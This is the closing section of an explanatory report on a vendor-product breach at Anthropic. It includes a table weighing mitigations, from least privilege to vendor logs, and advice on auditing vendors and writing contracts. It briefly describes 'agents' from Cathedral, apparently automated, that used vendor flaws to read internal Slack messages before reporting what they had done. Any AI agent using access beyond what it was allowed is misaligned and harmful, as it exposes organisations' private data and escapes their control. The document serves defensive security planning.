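| Least privilege | If a product could read data it didn't need | Cannot tell |
| Short-lived tokens | If the agents used stolen tokens | Cannot tell |
| Separate tool for sensitive research | If the exposed Slack messages were sensitive | Could have helped |
| Limit on bulk reading | If a thief had used the same route and could not avoid the limit | Could have reduced the possible loss |
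| Decoy records | If the agents had opened many records | Probably little help, if Cathedral read as little as it says |
| Automatic revocation | If Anthropic's early alerts covered the successful part | Cannot tell |
| Logs and prompt notice from vendors | After the break-in, to check for other intruders | Could have helped with the investigation |

The case for the separate tool is the strongest, because it would help no matter which vendor's product had the flaw. If any of the Slack messages the agents could reach contained real research secrets, moving those discussions to a separate tool would have protected them, provided the tool had no link to the affected products.

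Better vendor logs could support Anthropic's statement that it has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws, but they would not have kept the agents out.

Anthropic says it cut off the access on the same day, while Mandiant's median detection time is 14 days. This comparison makes Anthropic's detection look better than it was, because Cathedral reported what it had done, which most thieves don't do. Anthropic may also have already had some of the measures in the table, and they may be why Cathedral got no further.

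### Vendors that a company cannot audit

Most companies don't have the staff time to examine their vendors as closely as Anthropic can. If a proper review takes two days, one person would need 16 weeks to review 40 vendors, and some of the products would have changed by then.

A small company can avoid most of that work if it sorts its vendors by what their products can access. Perhaps five of the 40 hold salary or customer records, or can read internal messages. The company can then review those five carefully and spend much less time on the rest.

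For important vendors, the contract matters more than a long questionnaire about security procedures. It should require the vendor to record every access to the customer's data, keep the records for at least a year and hand them over on request. Mandiant advises companies to insist on detailed access logs before they buy a product. The contract should also require the vendor to report a suspected break-in within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know what happened, so that the customer can cancel tokens and change passwords in time to limit the damage.

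A contract can't guarantee that a vendor will do the security work it promises. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organizations had fully corrected missing or weak multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Half of the problems with weak passwords and badly set permissions remained after nearly eight months. A company that depends on a vendor should assume that some of the promised work is late, and give the vendor's product less data.

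Small customers usually can't negotiate terms, but they can compare vendors' standard contracts and avoid products that offer no access logs or include them only in plans they can't afford. Large customers have more power to change what vendors offer. If a company the size of Anthropic insists on detailed logs, the vendor has to build the feature, and can then offer it to a dental practice with 12 employees at little extra cost.
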